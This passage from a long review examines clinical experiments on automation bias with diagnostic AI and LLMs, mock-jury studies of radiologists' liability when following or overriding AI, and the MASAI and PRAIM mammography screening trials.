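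Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, each case should go either to the AI or to a human, and only rarely to a human assisted by AI. A hospital that followed this advice would let the system report the films it handles well and have radiologists read the rest. This arrangement would resemble selective review, except that radiologists would usually read without seeing the AI's answer.

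### Wrong advice from language models

The newer trials mostly use large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, which can argue for a wrong diagnosis in fluent prose. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan 75 minutes to work through six written cases. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training on LLMs, including how to evaluate LLM output critically. One group could consult ChatGPT-4o's unmodified recommendations, while the other could consult recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases. Consulting the recommendations was optional, and about 70% of the participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

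The doctors with error-free advice put the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, and those with flawed advice in 76.1%. The flawed advice contained errors in only half of the second group's cases. If those errors did not affect the doctors' diagnoses in the other half, the doctors were right in roughly 54% of the faulty cases using the adjusted difference between the groups, or 62% using the raw difference. Both figures are much better than the result of the mammogram experiment, but they include doctors who never consulted the faulty advice.

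Kücking, Busch and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making*, tested a narrower task with more people. 223 doctors and nurses made 1,338 decisions about whether photographs of wounds showed maceration, which is skin damage from prolonged moisture. Whether the AI was right affected their accuracy more than characteristics such as experience did. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, write that correct advice made participants ten times as likely to decide correctly, and that wrong advice pushed accuracy well below the baseline. The tenfold figure must refer to odds, unless participants were right less than a tenth of the time without help. If they were right 50% of the time without help, ten times the odds would mean they were right about 91%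 of the time with correct advice.

A doctor may also read an image correctly and still act on the AI's mistake. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a simulation in which trainee radiologists first put a breast image into a BI-RADS category and then chose what to do next. When the AI's risk estimate was wrong, the accuracy of their categories fell slightly, but not statistically significantly, while their decisions about the patient became clearly worse. In 19.4% of the cases they had categorised correctly, they changed the patient's management to follow the wrong estimate. An audit of their image readings alone would have missed most of the harm.

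*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed figures. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering alone, they saw the answer of an LLM-based system called CORA and the medical texts it cited. They judged whether each text supported CORA's answer, and kept or changed their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

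Physicians switched to the correct answer 64.3% of the time when they had been wrong and CORA was right. When they had been right and CORA was wrong, they kept the correct answer in 31 of 48 decisions, or 64.6%. They kept it in 23 of 25 decisions when they thought none of the cited texts supported CORA's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign good or bad citations at random, so the answers that seemed well supported may also have been more tempting.

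### Correct advice that doctors reject

Researchers have studied wrongful overrides less than automation bias, though several experiments measure both. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 difficult published cases. A control group worked without AI. The other three groups saw GPT-4's diagnosis as a bare answer, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or a step-by-step explanation.

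Radiologists who saw the step-by-step explanation followed about 30% of the wrong diagnoses and rejected 6% to 9% of the correct ones. Those who saw the ranked list followed 63% to 80% of the wrong first choices and rejected 12% to 25% of the correct ones. The list made both errors more common, so reducing one kind of error does not always increase the other.

Experience may have opposite effects on the two errors. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites research in which experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct AI advice, particularly when it contradicted their first diagnosis, while novices were more easily misled by wrong advice. The mammogram experiment supports only the finding about novices, since its very experienced radiologists did slightly better than the others when the suggestion was correct. Doctors often never find out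 whether a diagnosis was right, so they have little chance to learn when they should have followed the AI's advice.

Radiologists can also be more sceptical of a machine than of a colleague. In many breast-screening programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared second readers when the first reader was an AI and when it was a human. The odds of a correct final decision after a wrong first reading were about twice as high when that reading came from the AI. The second readers also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had correctly flagged. Overall accuracy was lower with the AI as first reader (80.8% against 85.0%) because the AI raised more false alarms at the chosen threshold.

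The table puts the two error rates side by side where the published figures allow it.

| Experiment | Share of AI outputs that were wrong | Wrong outputs that clinicians corrected | Correct outputs after which clinicians were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced radiologists | 30% after the first ten | 20% | 20% |
| Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced radiologists | 30% after the first ten | 46% | 18% |
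| Qazi and colleagues, flawed-advice group for errors, error-free group for correct outputs | 50% | about 54–62% (estimate) | about 10% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 12.5% | 34% | 10% |
| Spitzer and colleagues, step-by-step explanation | 20% | at most 70% | 6–9% |
| Spitzer and colleagues, ranked list | 35% | at most 20–37% | 12–25% |

The figures for Chanda and colleagues follow from their published counts. CORA was wrong in 92 of 736 decisions, and the physicians finished with the correct answer in 31 of these (34%). This is lower than the 64.6% above because it includes 44 decisions that the physicians had also got wrong on their own, and none of those ended up correct. For Spitzer and colleagues, the correction figures are upper limits, since a radiologist who rejects a wrong diagnosis may replace it with another wrong one.

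If a system is wrong in only one case in a hundred, checking every output would add more errors than it removes, even at the lowest rate of spoiled outputs in the table, about 6%. But the cases were chosen to be hard, and doctors would presumably spoil far fewer outputs on easy cases.

### When the model alone does better

Several trials also tested the model by itself. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly gave half of 50 American doctors access to GPT-4 in addition to their usual reference sources. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median score was 76% for doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The doctors with GPT-4 spent 519 seconds on a case and the others 565, which was not a significant difference either. Access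 to GPT-4 therefore gave the doctors almost no benefit, even though the model on its own scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

Later trials found larger benefits for doctors, but did not show that doctors with AI help outperformed the model alone. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), GPT-4 raised doctors' scores on patient care decisions in a second trial by Goh's team, but the doctors took longer and did not clearly do better than GPT-4 alone. In the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, GPT-4 was more accurate than every group of radiologists, including the group given step-by-step explanations, which beat the control group by 12.2 points.

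In Chanda and colleagues' study, the physicians corrected 31 of CORA's 92 errors but gave a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 decisions in which CORA was right. They finished with 128 errors, 36 more than if they had copied CORA every time. Without CORA they would have made 215. The collaboration therefore looks like a success when compared with physicians working alone, but not when compared with CORA working alone.

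Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) pooled 106 experiments, medical and otherwise, in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, humans and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when the humans were better than the AI at the task, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This is a problem for oversight, because a hospital has most reason to delegate when the AI is better. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, attribute the average shortfall partly to complacency and automation bias.

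The meta-analysis covers experiments published up to mid-2023, before most of the LLM trials. *AI Consilium* cites reviews from 2026 which find that the results of combining doctors with LLMs vary widely between studies. The newer trials fit Vaccaro and colleagues' average, but they don't establish that doctors add nothing. When an LLM is given a written case, someone has already done the hardest part of the work by asking the right questions, examining the patient and deciding which findings matter. The LLM would lack that advantage in a clinic. This objection applies less to radiology, where the doctor and the AI read the same film.

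### Attempts to improve checking

#### Explanations

Berz's conditions and the US device exemption are both based on the idea that doctors judge an output better when they can see the reasons for it. The experiments give this idea limited support. When Jabbour and colleagues highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the biased model, the loss of accuracy fell from 11.3 points to 9.1, which was not a significant improvement. Mishra and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which AI advice improved people's performance, but explanations did not improve it further.

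The step-by-step explanations that Spitzer and colleagues tested look like an exception. But GPT-4 was also right more often when it explained its steps (80% of cases) than when it gave only the answer (75%). The format still helped after the researchers adjusted for this difference, but its advantage disappeared when they looked only at cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format. That comparison is inconclusive because it left out the cases where the format could have mattered most. The evidence against the ranked list is stronger, because radiologists followed wrong answers in that format at least twice as often as in the other two.

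Citations, which are meant to let doctors verify an answer, have a similar weakness. A text about the right disease can appear to support a wrong answer, and doctors are then more likely to give up a correct diagnosis. CORA's answers were more often correct when physicians thought a source supported them, but a court would still be assuming too much if it treated the availability of sources as proof that a doctor could have caught the error.

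#### Warnings and confidence scores

Training did not prevent the loss of accuracy in the trial by Qazi and colleagues, though it may have reduced the loss, since the trial had no untrained group for comparison. Simple warnings also have a poor record. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes research on chest X-rays in which clinicians, some of them experts, followed wrong AI advice even after being told that the system was unreliable. Making people aware of automation bias, as one clause in Article 14 of the EU AI Act aims to do, may therefore achieve little.

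A warning about a particular output seems to work better. In a follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 trained doctors judged six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings from three LLMs from different families. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, with an uncertainty range of 1.4 to 13.9. In the first trial, the inserted errors had lowered doctors' scores by about 14 points.

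This is the most promising result for selective review, since a hospital could send only the red and amber outputs to a doctor. An important weakness is that the researchers had inserted the errors, so the three other models were unlikely to make the same ones. On a naturally difficult case, all four models might give the same wrong diagnosis, and the light would be green. The trial also does not show how much of the benefit came from the traffic light and how much from the accuracy figure.

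A reassuring signal can cause harm by making people trust an AI too much. Mishra and colleagues asked 240 members of the public to judge used-car prices with the help of an AI that analysed both photographs and technical specifications. Some participants saw whether the two analyses agreed. Agreement made them follow the AI more, even though in this experiment the AI was right equally often whether or not the analyses agreed. Disagreement did not make them more critical. These results may not apply to doctors, but a hospital that introduces traffic lights should test what happens when the AI is wrong despite a green light.

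#### Judging the case first

A doctor who commits to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer has her own opinion to defend. Liu and colleagues recommend this order for trainees. Chanda and colleagues used it, and their physicians still gave up a correct answer in about a third of the decisions in which CORA contradicted it. No group in their study saw CORA's answer first, so the results can't show whether the order helped.

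*AI Consilium* describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which some doctors received the AI's opinion before forming their own and others received it afterwards as a second opinion. Both groups diagnosed better than doctors with conventional resources, but doctors working with the AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone. Spitzer and colleagues cite older research on diagnostic software in which early suggestions improved accuracy, but suggestions given after a doctor had formed a hypothesis made little difference. Answering first may therefore protect doctors from bad advice but also make them less open to good advice.

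It also takes time, because the radiologist has to read every film in full. Mishra and colleagues mention a broader group of methods, called cognitive forcing, that make it harder to accept an AI's advice without thinking. These reduce overreliance but require more effort. A hospital could use them only for the outputs its selection rule picks.

### Differences from clinical practice

Faults are much more common in the experiments than in hospitals. Between an eighth and a half of the AI outputs in the table were wrong, compared with about one cleared film in 130 in East Kent and one in 1,090 in Moscow. Doctors who see several obvious mistakes within an hour have reason to become suspicious, whereas a radiologist may go months without seeing one. This suggests the experiments overstate how many errors doctors would catch in routine work. But some experiments made doctors less suspicious than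 they should be in practice. In Kücking's *Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support* (2024), an earlier wound experiment, participants did not know that the recommendations could be wrong.

No patient was at risk, which may have made the participants less careful. They also had no queue of other patients and no interruptions, and they knew researchers were studying their answers. The time allowed varied widely. Qazi and colleagues gave doctors about twelve minutes per case, while Chanda and colleagues expected all 16 questions to take 20 to 30 minutes, or less than two minutes each. A doctor in practice may have less time than that, but she can ask a colleague, order another test or see the patient again next week. Chanda and colleagues told their participants not to consult anyone.

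*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most randomised trials of LLMs use fixed written cases. Its own experiment was closer to practice, with an AI that made spoken suggestions while a doctor talked to a simulated patient, and also found signs of overreliance. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, no comparable experiment has given sonographers wrong AI suggestions during a live ultrasound scan.

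None of these experiments reproduces the case of the missed tumour. Participants in the LLM trials were given a diagnosis they could question, but a radiologist checking films the AI has cleared has no such diagnosis, and may have read hundreds of normal films before reaching one that shows a tumour.

### How much ability a duty to override can assume

No group in these experiments could have met a duty to correct every faulty output. Most of the doctors were qualified, many were experienced, and some had special training and plenty of time, but they still missed at least three in ten errors, and usually more. A court that inferred carelessness from a missed error would find nearly all of them careless.

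A duty to act on a visible warning is more realistic. The dermatology physicians almost always kept their own correct answers when they saw nothing in the sources to support CORA's answer, and the traffic light improved doctors' reasoning. Gaube and colleagues write that error detection depends on whether errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them, and whether the available interventions work. The producer and the hospital largely control whether errors are detectable, because they decide what the doctor sees next to the output.

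The experiments give less support to Ueda and colleagues' rule, derived from Japanese law, that a doctor must make her own judgment when she and the AI disagree. Physicians gave up a correct answer in 17 of 48 decisions where they disagreed with the AI, and trainee radiologists did something similar in almost a fifth of the cases they had read correctly. A mistake this common can still be negligent, but the hospital can foresee it. A hospital that relies on a doctor's disagreement as its main safeguard should at least make disagreeing easy, for instance by sending disputed cases to a second reader instead of asking the doctor to justify herself.

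The law has the least basis for assuming that clinicians can catch an AI error when the system reports nothing wrong and the error isn't obvious from the film. To defend its human check in such a case, a hospital would need results from its own radiologists, working at their normal speed on films its own system got wrong.

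## Mock-jury experiments on doctors who follow or override AI

In the United States, jurors decide many of the malpractice claims that go to trial, so a doctor's legal risk depends partly on what ordinary people think of her response to an AI system. Researchers cannot yet learn this from real verdicts, because most malpractice claims are settled privately. They instead invent a case, write several versions that differ in one or two facts, and ask people how they would judge the doctor. Each participant reads one randomly chosen version, so a clear difference in the answers probably comes from the facts the researchers changed.

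The answers also matter for claims that never reach a jury. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) point out in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* that the likely outcome of a trial influences what the parties will accept in a settlement.

### A missed abnormality that the AI flagged

In June 2025, Michael Bernstein, a psychologist at Brown University, and colleagues published a mock-jury study in the journal *NEJM AI*. According to 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*, the participants were 1,334 US adults aged 18 to 89 whose primary language was English. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that they were split into groups of 652 and 682. One group read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed on a CT scan, which left the patient with irreversible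 brain damage. The other read about one who missed lung cancer on a CT scan, and the patient died.

Each case had five versions:

- the radiologist worked without AI;
- the AI also found nothing;
- the AI flagged the abnormality;
- the AI also found nothing, and participants learned how often its all-clears are wrong (its false omission rate);
- the AI flagged the abnormality, and participants learned how often its alarms are false (its false discovery rate).

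*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that when the AI had flagged what the radiologist missed, 72.9% of participants sided with the patient in the brain-bleed case and 78.7% in the lung-cancer case. If participants were split equally among the versions of each case, each figure comes from about 130 people and could be off by seven or eight points. Participants sided with the patient less often when the AI had agreed with the radiologist, but agreement gave the radiologist no clear protection compared with working without AI. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein warns that missing something the AI correctly found could be worse for a radiologist than missing it without AI.

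The radiologist made the same mistake and the patient suffered the same harm in every version. Blaming the radiologist more after a flag makes some sense, because a flag is a reason to look again. The flag may also strengthen hindsight bias. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin's observation that once someone has pointed out an abnormality on an image, jurors find it hard to excuse the specialist who missed it.

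How much a flag should count depends on how often the system raises false alarms. Participants in Bernstein's study seem to have taken this into account, since fewer of them sided with the patient when they knew the AI's error rates. A high false discovery rate can help a radiologist by making it more reasonable to have dismissed a flag, while a low false omission rate can help by suggesting that an abnormality the AI also missed was hard to see.

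Brian Sheppard, a law professor who works with Bernstein, told AJMC (2026), the website of *The American Journal of Managed Care*, that simple figures such as false positive rates can strongly influence how juries see liability. A hospital that checks a sample of its system's outputs would have these figures for its own patients. Otherwise, it would have to rely on the producer's figures, and the patient's lawyers could object that those came from different patients and machines.

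### Reading the scan before and after the AI

In March 2026 the same team published a second experiment, in *Nature Health*, based on the brain-bleed case. The radiologist reads a CT scan of a patient with a suspected stroke and misses a bleed that the AI has flagged. The patient then receives t-PA, a clot-dissolving drug, which makes the bleeding worse (AJMC, 2026).

The team randomly assigned 282 participants to one of two versions of the case. In one, the radiologist looked at the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, she looked at it both before and after seeing the AI's result. She found no bleed in either version. Nearly 75% of participants thought the radiologist who looked once had breached her duty of care, compared with 53% for the one who looked twice. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes this as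 "almost 50% more likely", but 75% is only about 42% more than 53%. The observed gap was 22 points, but with roughly 140 people per version, the true gap could plausibly be between 11 and 33.

Even when the radiologist read the scan twice, more than half of the participants found a breach. Still, the second reading had a large effect for something that did not help the patient in the story. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that jurors may reward a deliberate process, while a single reading may look like deference to the AI. But the radiologist who read the scan only once had rejected the AI's flag, so deference does not fit the case. A simpler explanation is that participants thought she had not tried hard enough.

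Reading scans twice takes time that the hospital bought the AI system to save. Suppose a system flags 100 scans out of 1,000. If radiologists read only the flagged scans, they do 100 readings. If they have to read each flagged scan both before and after seeing the AI's result, they must first read all 1,000, because nobody knows in advance which ones the system will flag. The 100 repeat readings bring the total to 1,100, which is more than the hospital needed before it had the system.

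A hospital could reduce this by sending the radiologist the 100 flagged scans mixed with 100 others, and showing her the AI's flags only after she had read them all. That would take 300 readings and preserve her independent first opinion. The *Nature Health* experiment did not test how jurors would judge this arrangement. Bernstein and colleagues expect a first reading without AI to reduce automation bias and so improve accuracy, but experiments with clinicians give this only mixed support.

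### Treatment advice from an AI system

In March 2020, before chatbots made AI familiar to most people, Tobia and colleagues asked a nationally representative sample of 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor who received treatment advice from an AI. In the story, a hospital's AI system recommends a dose of a chemotherapy drug for a woman with ovarian cancer, either the standard one (900 mg every three weeks) or a very unusual one (4,500 mg every three weeks). The doctor either follows the recommendation or gives the other dose, and the patient is harmed in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision, with higher ratings meaning less blame.

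Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with American and German adults in 2023 and with German doctors in 2023 and 2024. They included doctors because German courts appoint independent medical experts, whose opinion often decides a malpractice case. The table gives the average ratings.

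| AI recommended | Doctor's response | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Followed | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose | Rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Unusual dose | Followed | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose | Rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

(The paper prints the German doctors' rating for following the unusual advice as 60.07, which must be a misprint for 6.07 on a seven-point scale.)

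In all four samples, people judged a doctor more kindly if she followed an AI's advice to give the standard dose than if she rejected it. When the AI recommended the unusual dose, they judged her about the same whether she followed or rejected the advice. These results suggest that departing from standard care on an AI's advice is less legally risky than lawyers had thought. They had worried that this risk would lead doctors to ignore unusual AI advice.

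A doctor who rejected advice to give the standard dose departed from both the AI and standard care, so the comparison above mixes two reasons for blame. Comparing doctors who gave the same dose separates the two reasons. In 2020 the AI's support raised an American doctor's rating by 1.22 points, whether she gave the standard dose or the unusual one. Tacconelli and colleagues rightly say that the pattern held in 2023, but the AI's support then raised the rating by only 0.42 points, about a third as much. The two studies differed somewhat in how they recruited people and worded the question, so the decline does not prove that Americans became less impressed by AI.

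Another reason for caution about the 2020 figures is that Tobia and colleagues excluded 693 people for failing comprehension checks, and the exclusions were uneven across groups. The group that read about a doctor following standard advice ended with 401 people, and the group that read about a doctor rejecting unusual advice with 284. Tobia and colleagues report that the results were similar with everyone included.

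### How the findings fit together

Tobia and colleagues point out that, in their experiment, the AI's advice was wrong for the patient whenever the doctor followed it and right whenever she rejected it. Their participants therefore blamed doctors less for following a mistaken AI than for overriding a correct one. Similarly, Bernstein's participants were harder on a radiologist who dismissed a correct AI flag than on one who missed an abnormality that the AI also missed.

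The studies seem to disagree about whether agreeing with an AI protects a doctor. Tobia and colleagues found that accepting an AI's advice protected doctors compared with rejecting it, but they did not test a version without AI. Bernstein's study included a version without AI, and agreeing with the AI brought no clear benefit compared with that version. These results probably mean that jurors penalise doctors for disagreeing with an AI that turns out to be right, and give them little credit for agreeing with one that turns out to be wrong.

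Disagreement with an AI can also damage a doctor's reputation outside court. In Shannon (2026), *In online experiment, AI disagreement increased perceived laziness and uncertainty*, participants had a stress-management session with a doctor simulated by a language model. They perceived the doctor as lazier when an AI disagreed with the doctor. The experiment did not measure views on liability.

### Blame shifting to the doctor

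Christopher Myers, a professor at Johns Hopkins University's business school, and two co-authors argued in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025 that people think the human operator controls how AI is used, and that responsibility therefore "unduly shifts to the human operator". According to Bettelheim, they observed that people consistently see doctors as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. In Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025), Myers says that AI risks placing an "almost superhuman" burden on doctors, who are expected to use it to reduce errors but must also know when to override it.

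Their article was an opinion piece and reported no new experiment. Bernstein's studies cannot confirm the claim about vendors and hospitals either, because the defendant in the hypothetical cases was the radiologist. A jury that could also make the hospital or the vendor pay might blame the radiologist less.

### The incentive to defer or to order more tests

A doctor who expects such verdicts has a reason to act on every AI flag, even one she believes is false. Grayson Baird, who worked on both of Bernstein's studies, says, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." A doctor who orders another scan for this reason puts the patient through anxiety and discomfort, and whoever pays for the patient's care has to pay for the scan. Bernstein warns of more defensive medicine, meaning tests that doctors order to protect themselves rather than because the patient needs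 them.

In Berz's breast-screening example, about 89 of the 98 alarms are false. A doctor who sends all 98 women for further tests never has to defend dismissing an alarm, but her judgment then contributes nothing to how alarms are handled. If she could safely have ruled out cancer in half of the 89 healthy women, about 44 of them undergo further tests to protect her legally.

The incentive also directs her attention to the wrong films if the aim is to catch faulty all-clears. She can expect harsh treatment from jurors if she dismisses a flag. If she accepts a faulty all-clear, her position with jurors is not clearly worse than if she had worked without AI. Fear of a verdict therefore gives her more reason to examine flagged films closely than cleared ones, even though her own reading is the only other safeguard against missing a tumour on a cleared film.

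The incentive to follow the AI has limits, even for a doctor who cares only about being sued. Tobia and colleagues distinguish the chance that the patient is harmed from the chance that a jury then finds against the doctor. Suppose she would lose 75% of cases after rejecting the AI's advice and 50% after following it. Rejecting the advice would still reduce her overall risk of liability if it made harm less than two-thirds as likely. A doctor who is confident that the AI is badly wrong should therefore override it to protect herself as well as the patient, and the pressure to defer is strongest when she is unsure.

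None of these experiments measured how doctors behave in practice. Tacconelli and colleagues doubt that doctors calculate their legal risk before each decision, and expect malpractice norms to influence them indirectly, through hospital policies, professional guidance and insurers. For example, a hospital might require a follow-up scan after every AI flag. Such a rule would have the same effect as doctors' own fear of being sued, even on doctors who didn't know about the mock-jury research.

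### How far the verdicts resemble real ones

Participants in these experiments read short texts online and answered alone. They did not see the patient or the doctor, and received far less information than a jury would. In a real trial, each side would normally call an expert witness to defend or criticise the doctor's decision. Tobia and colleagues do not know whether jurors would tend to believe the expert who favours the AI. A judge would also instruct real jurors on the law, whereas participants had only a brief question about the duty of care or what a reasonable doctor would do.

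Real jurors also deliberate, which could widen the gap in how they judge the two radiologists. Suppose a court draws 12 jurors at random from the people in the *Nature Health* experiment. If 75% of individuals find a breach, there is about a 95% chance that at least seven of the 12 start out with that view. If 53% do, the chance is about 47%. A jury that usually follows its initial majority would therefore treat the two radiologists even more differently than individuals did. But discussion might also lead jurors to notice that the second reading changed nothing for the patient.

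The results apply less readily to countries without malpractice juries. In England, judges normally decide clinical negligence claims, with the help of expert evidence. The German doctors are the closest comparison, and they were more lenient than the lay participants. Tacconelli and colleagues recruited them from four academic hospitals and caution that they may lack the specialist and courtroom experience of court experts.

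The invented cases also cover only a few of the situations a doctor may face. All of them end in harm, and Bernstein's radiologists are always wrong. His studies did not test how jurors would treat a radiologist who accepts a false alarm and sends a healthy patient for a biopsy that causes an injury. The version in which the AI also found nothing is closest to the case of the missed tumour, but Bernstein varied what the AI reported, not how long the radiologist looked. Jurors might be much less forgiving if they learned that she had signed the report after a four-second glance.

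## Trials and records of AI systems in use

Breast-cancer screening provides the best evidence of what happens when hospitals reduce human checking under a set rule. European programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram, so they can drop one reading and still have a person see every image. Swedish researchers tested this in MASAI, to their knowledge the first randomised trial of AI in mammography screening.

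### One reader or two in the MASAI trial

Between April 2021 and December 2022, a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women in southwest Sweden to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI support. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, describe how reading with AI support worked:

1. An AI system called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with settings that should have put about a tenth of examinations at each score.
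2. One radiologist read each examination that scored 1 to 9, and two radiologists read each one that scored 10.
3. Radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 to 10 the system also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists had instructions to switch the marks on only at the end of their reading.
4. If the score was in roughly the top 1%, radiologists were supposed to recall the woman for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.
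5. Radiologists made every final decision and could take difficult cases to a meeting of two colleagues.

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

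Radiologists' reading work fell by 44.2%, false alarms hardly changed, and 76 more cancers were found. According to Healthcare in Europe, the researchers would have accepted any detection rate above three cancers per 1,000 women. Double reading normally found five, but they allowed for a lower rate because a single reader might miss more.

The last row of the table, the rate of interval cancers, matters most for patients wrongly given a clear result. Interval cancers are those diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening round, or within two years of the last one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report that the rate with AI support was 0.88 times the rate with double reading, with an uncertainty range of 0.65 to 1.18. They had decided in advance to accept a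 rate up to 20% higher, and the top of the range is just inside that limit. The trial therefore makes a large increase in missed cancers unlikely, but it does not establish a decrease. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reported that AI "reduced interval cancers", but also quoted Gommers as saying that the trial was too small to show superiority.

The rates imply about 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 without, a difference of only 11, so most of the 76 extra cancers found with AI support are not yet matched by interval cancers in the other group. The next screening would probably have found some of them, and others might never have harmed the woman. Reassuringly, radiologists using AI did not find more of the lowest-grade in-situ cancers, which are the most likely to be harmless, and most of the extra cancers were small invasive tumours.

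Radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the 655 women whose scores were in the extra-high category, dismissing about 400 warnings despite their instructions. Hernström and colleagues take this as evidence that radiologists must keep the final decision, since recalling all these women would have increased recalls by more than a third. That is a good argument for keeping recalls low, but whether the dismissals were right depends on how many of the women who weren't recalled had cancer, which the dismissal rate doesn't show.

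In the trial, Hernström and colleagues also used automation bias on purpose, showing radiologists the scores so that they would raise fewer false alarms on low-risk films and miss fewer cancers on high-risk ones. But a radiologist who sees a low score may look less carefully for a cancer the system has missed. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a retrospective study of older mammograms, found that the version of Transpara used in MASAI gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening and 45.0% of interval cancers. Under the MASAI rule, about one in eight of the cancers found at screening would have gone to a single reader who was told the risk was lower.

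The trial took place in one region, with one AI system and one make of mammography machine. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, reports that in a second Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, AI and one radiologist together found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists, and AI alone found 0.98 times as many. The review advises against averaging the results of such trials because they were designed to answer different questions. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that AI support in Denmark's national programme coincided with a 33.5% fall in reading work and a drop in false alarms from 2.39% to 1.63%.

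### The German PRAIM study and its safety net

In a study called PRAIM, German researchers examined a different use of AI in ordinary screening at 12 sites. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) report in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* that 119 radiologists read the mammograms of 461,818 women. Two radiologists still read every examination, so the study did not reduce the number of readings. An examination counted as AI-supported if at least one of the two used the AI viewer.

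The AI system tagged 56.7% of examinations as normal. It also had a safety net for the roughly 1.5% it classified as highly suspicious. The radiologist first read such an examination without seeing any warning. An alert marking the suspicious area appeared only if she judged the examination unsuspicious, and she then had to reconsider and accept or reject the suggestion.

The safety net showed 2,233 alerts, and radiologists accepted 1,077, or 48%. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, roughly one cancer for every eleven alerts shown. Eisemann and colleagues write that radiologists would otherwise have missed these cancers. That may be slightly too strong, because the other radiologist could have noticed some of them. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether radiologists were right to reject the other 1,156 alerts.

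After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6%, and slightly fewer women were recalled with AI support. This is weaker evidence than MASAI's similar result because radiologists chose which examinations to read with AI. Some read the examinations tagged as normal in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer at first could not enlarge all four images at once. The AI group therefore received a disproportionate number of easy cases. In MASAI, radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's examinations to read.

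Eisemann and colleagues discovered the problem during the study and changed their analysis to correct for it, giving most weight to pairs of radiologists who often worked both with and without AI. They tested the correction thoroughly, but more than half of the reported benefit depends on it being right, because the unadjusted detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without, an increase of about 8%. PRAIM also had no interval-cancer results at publication, and part of the increase came from in-situ cancers, which may be harmless.

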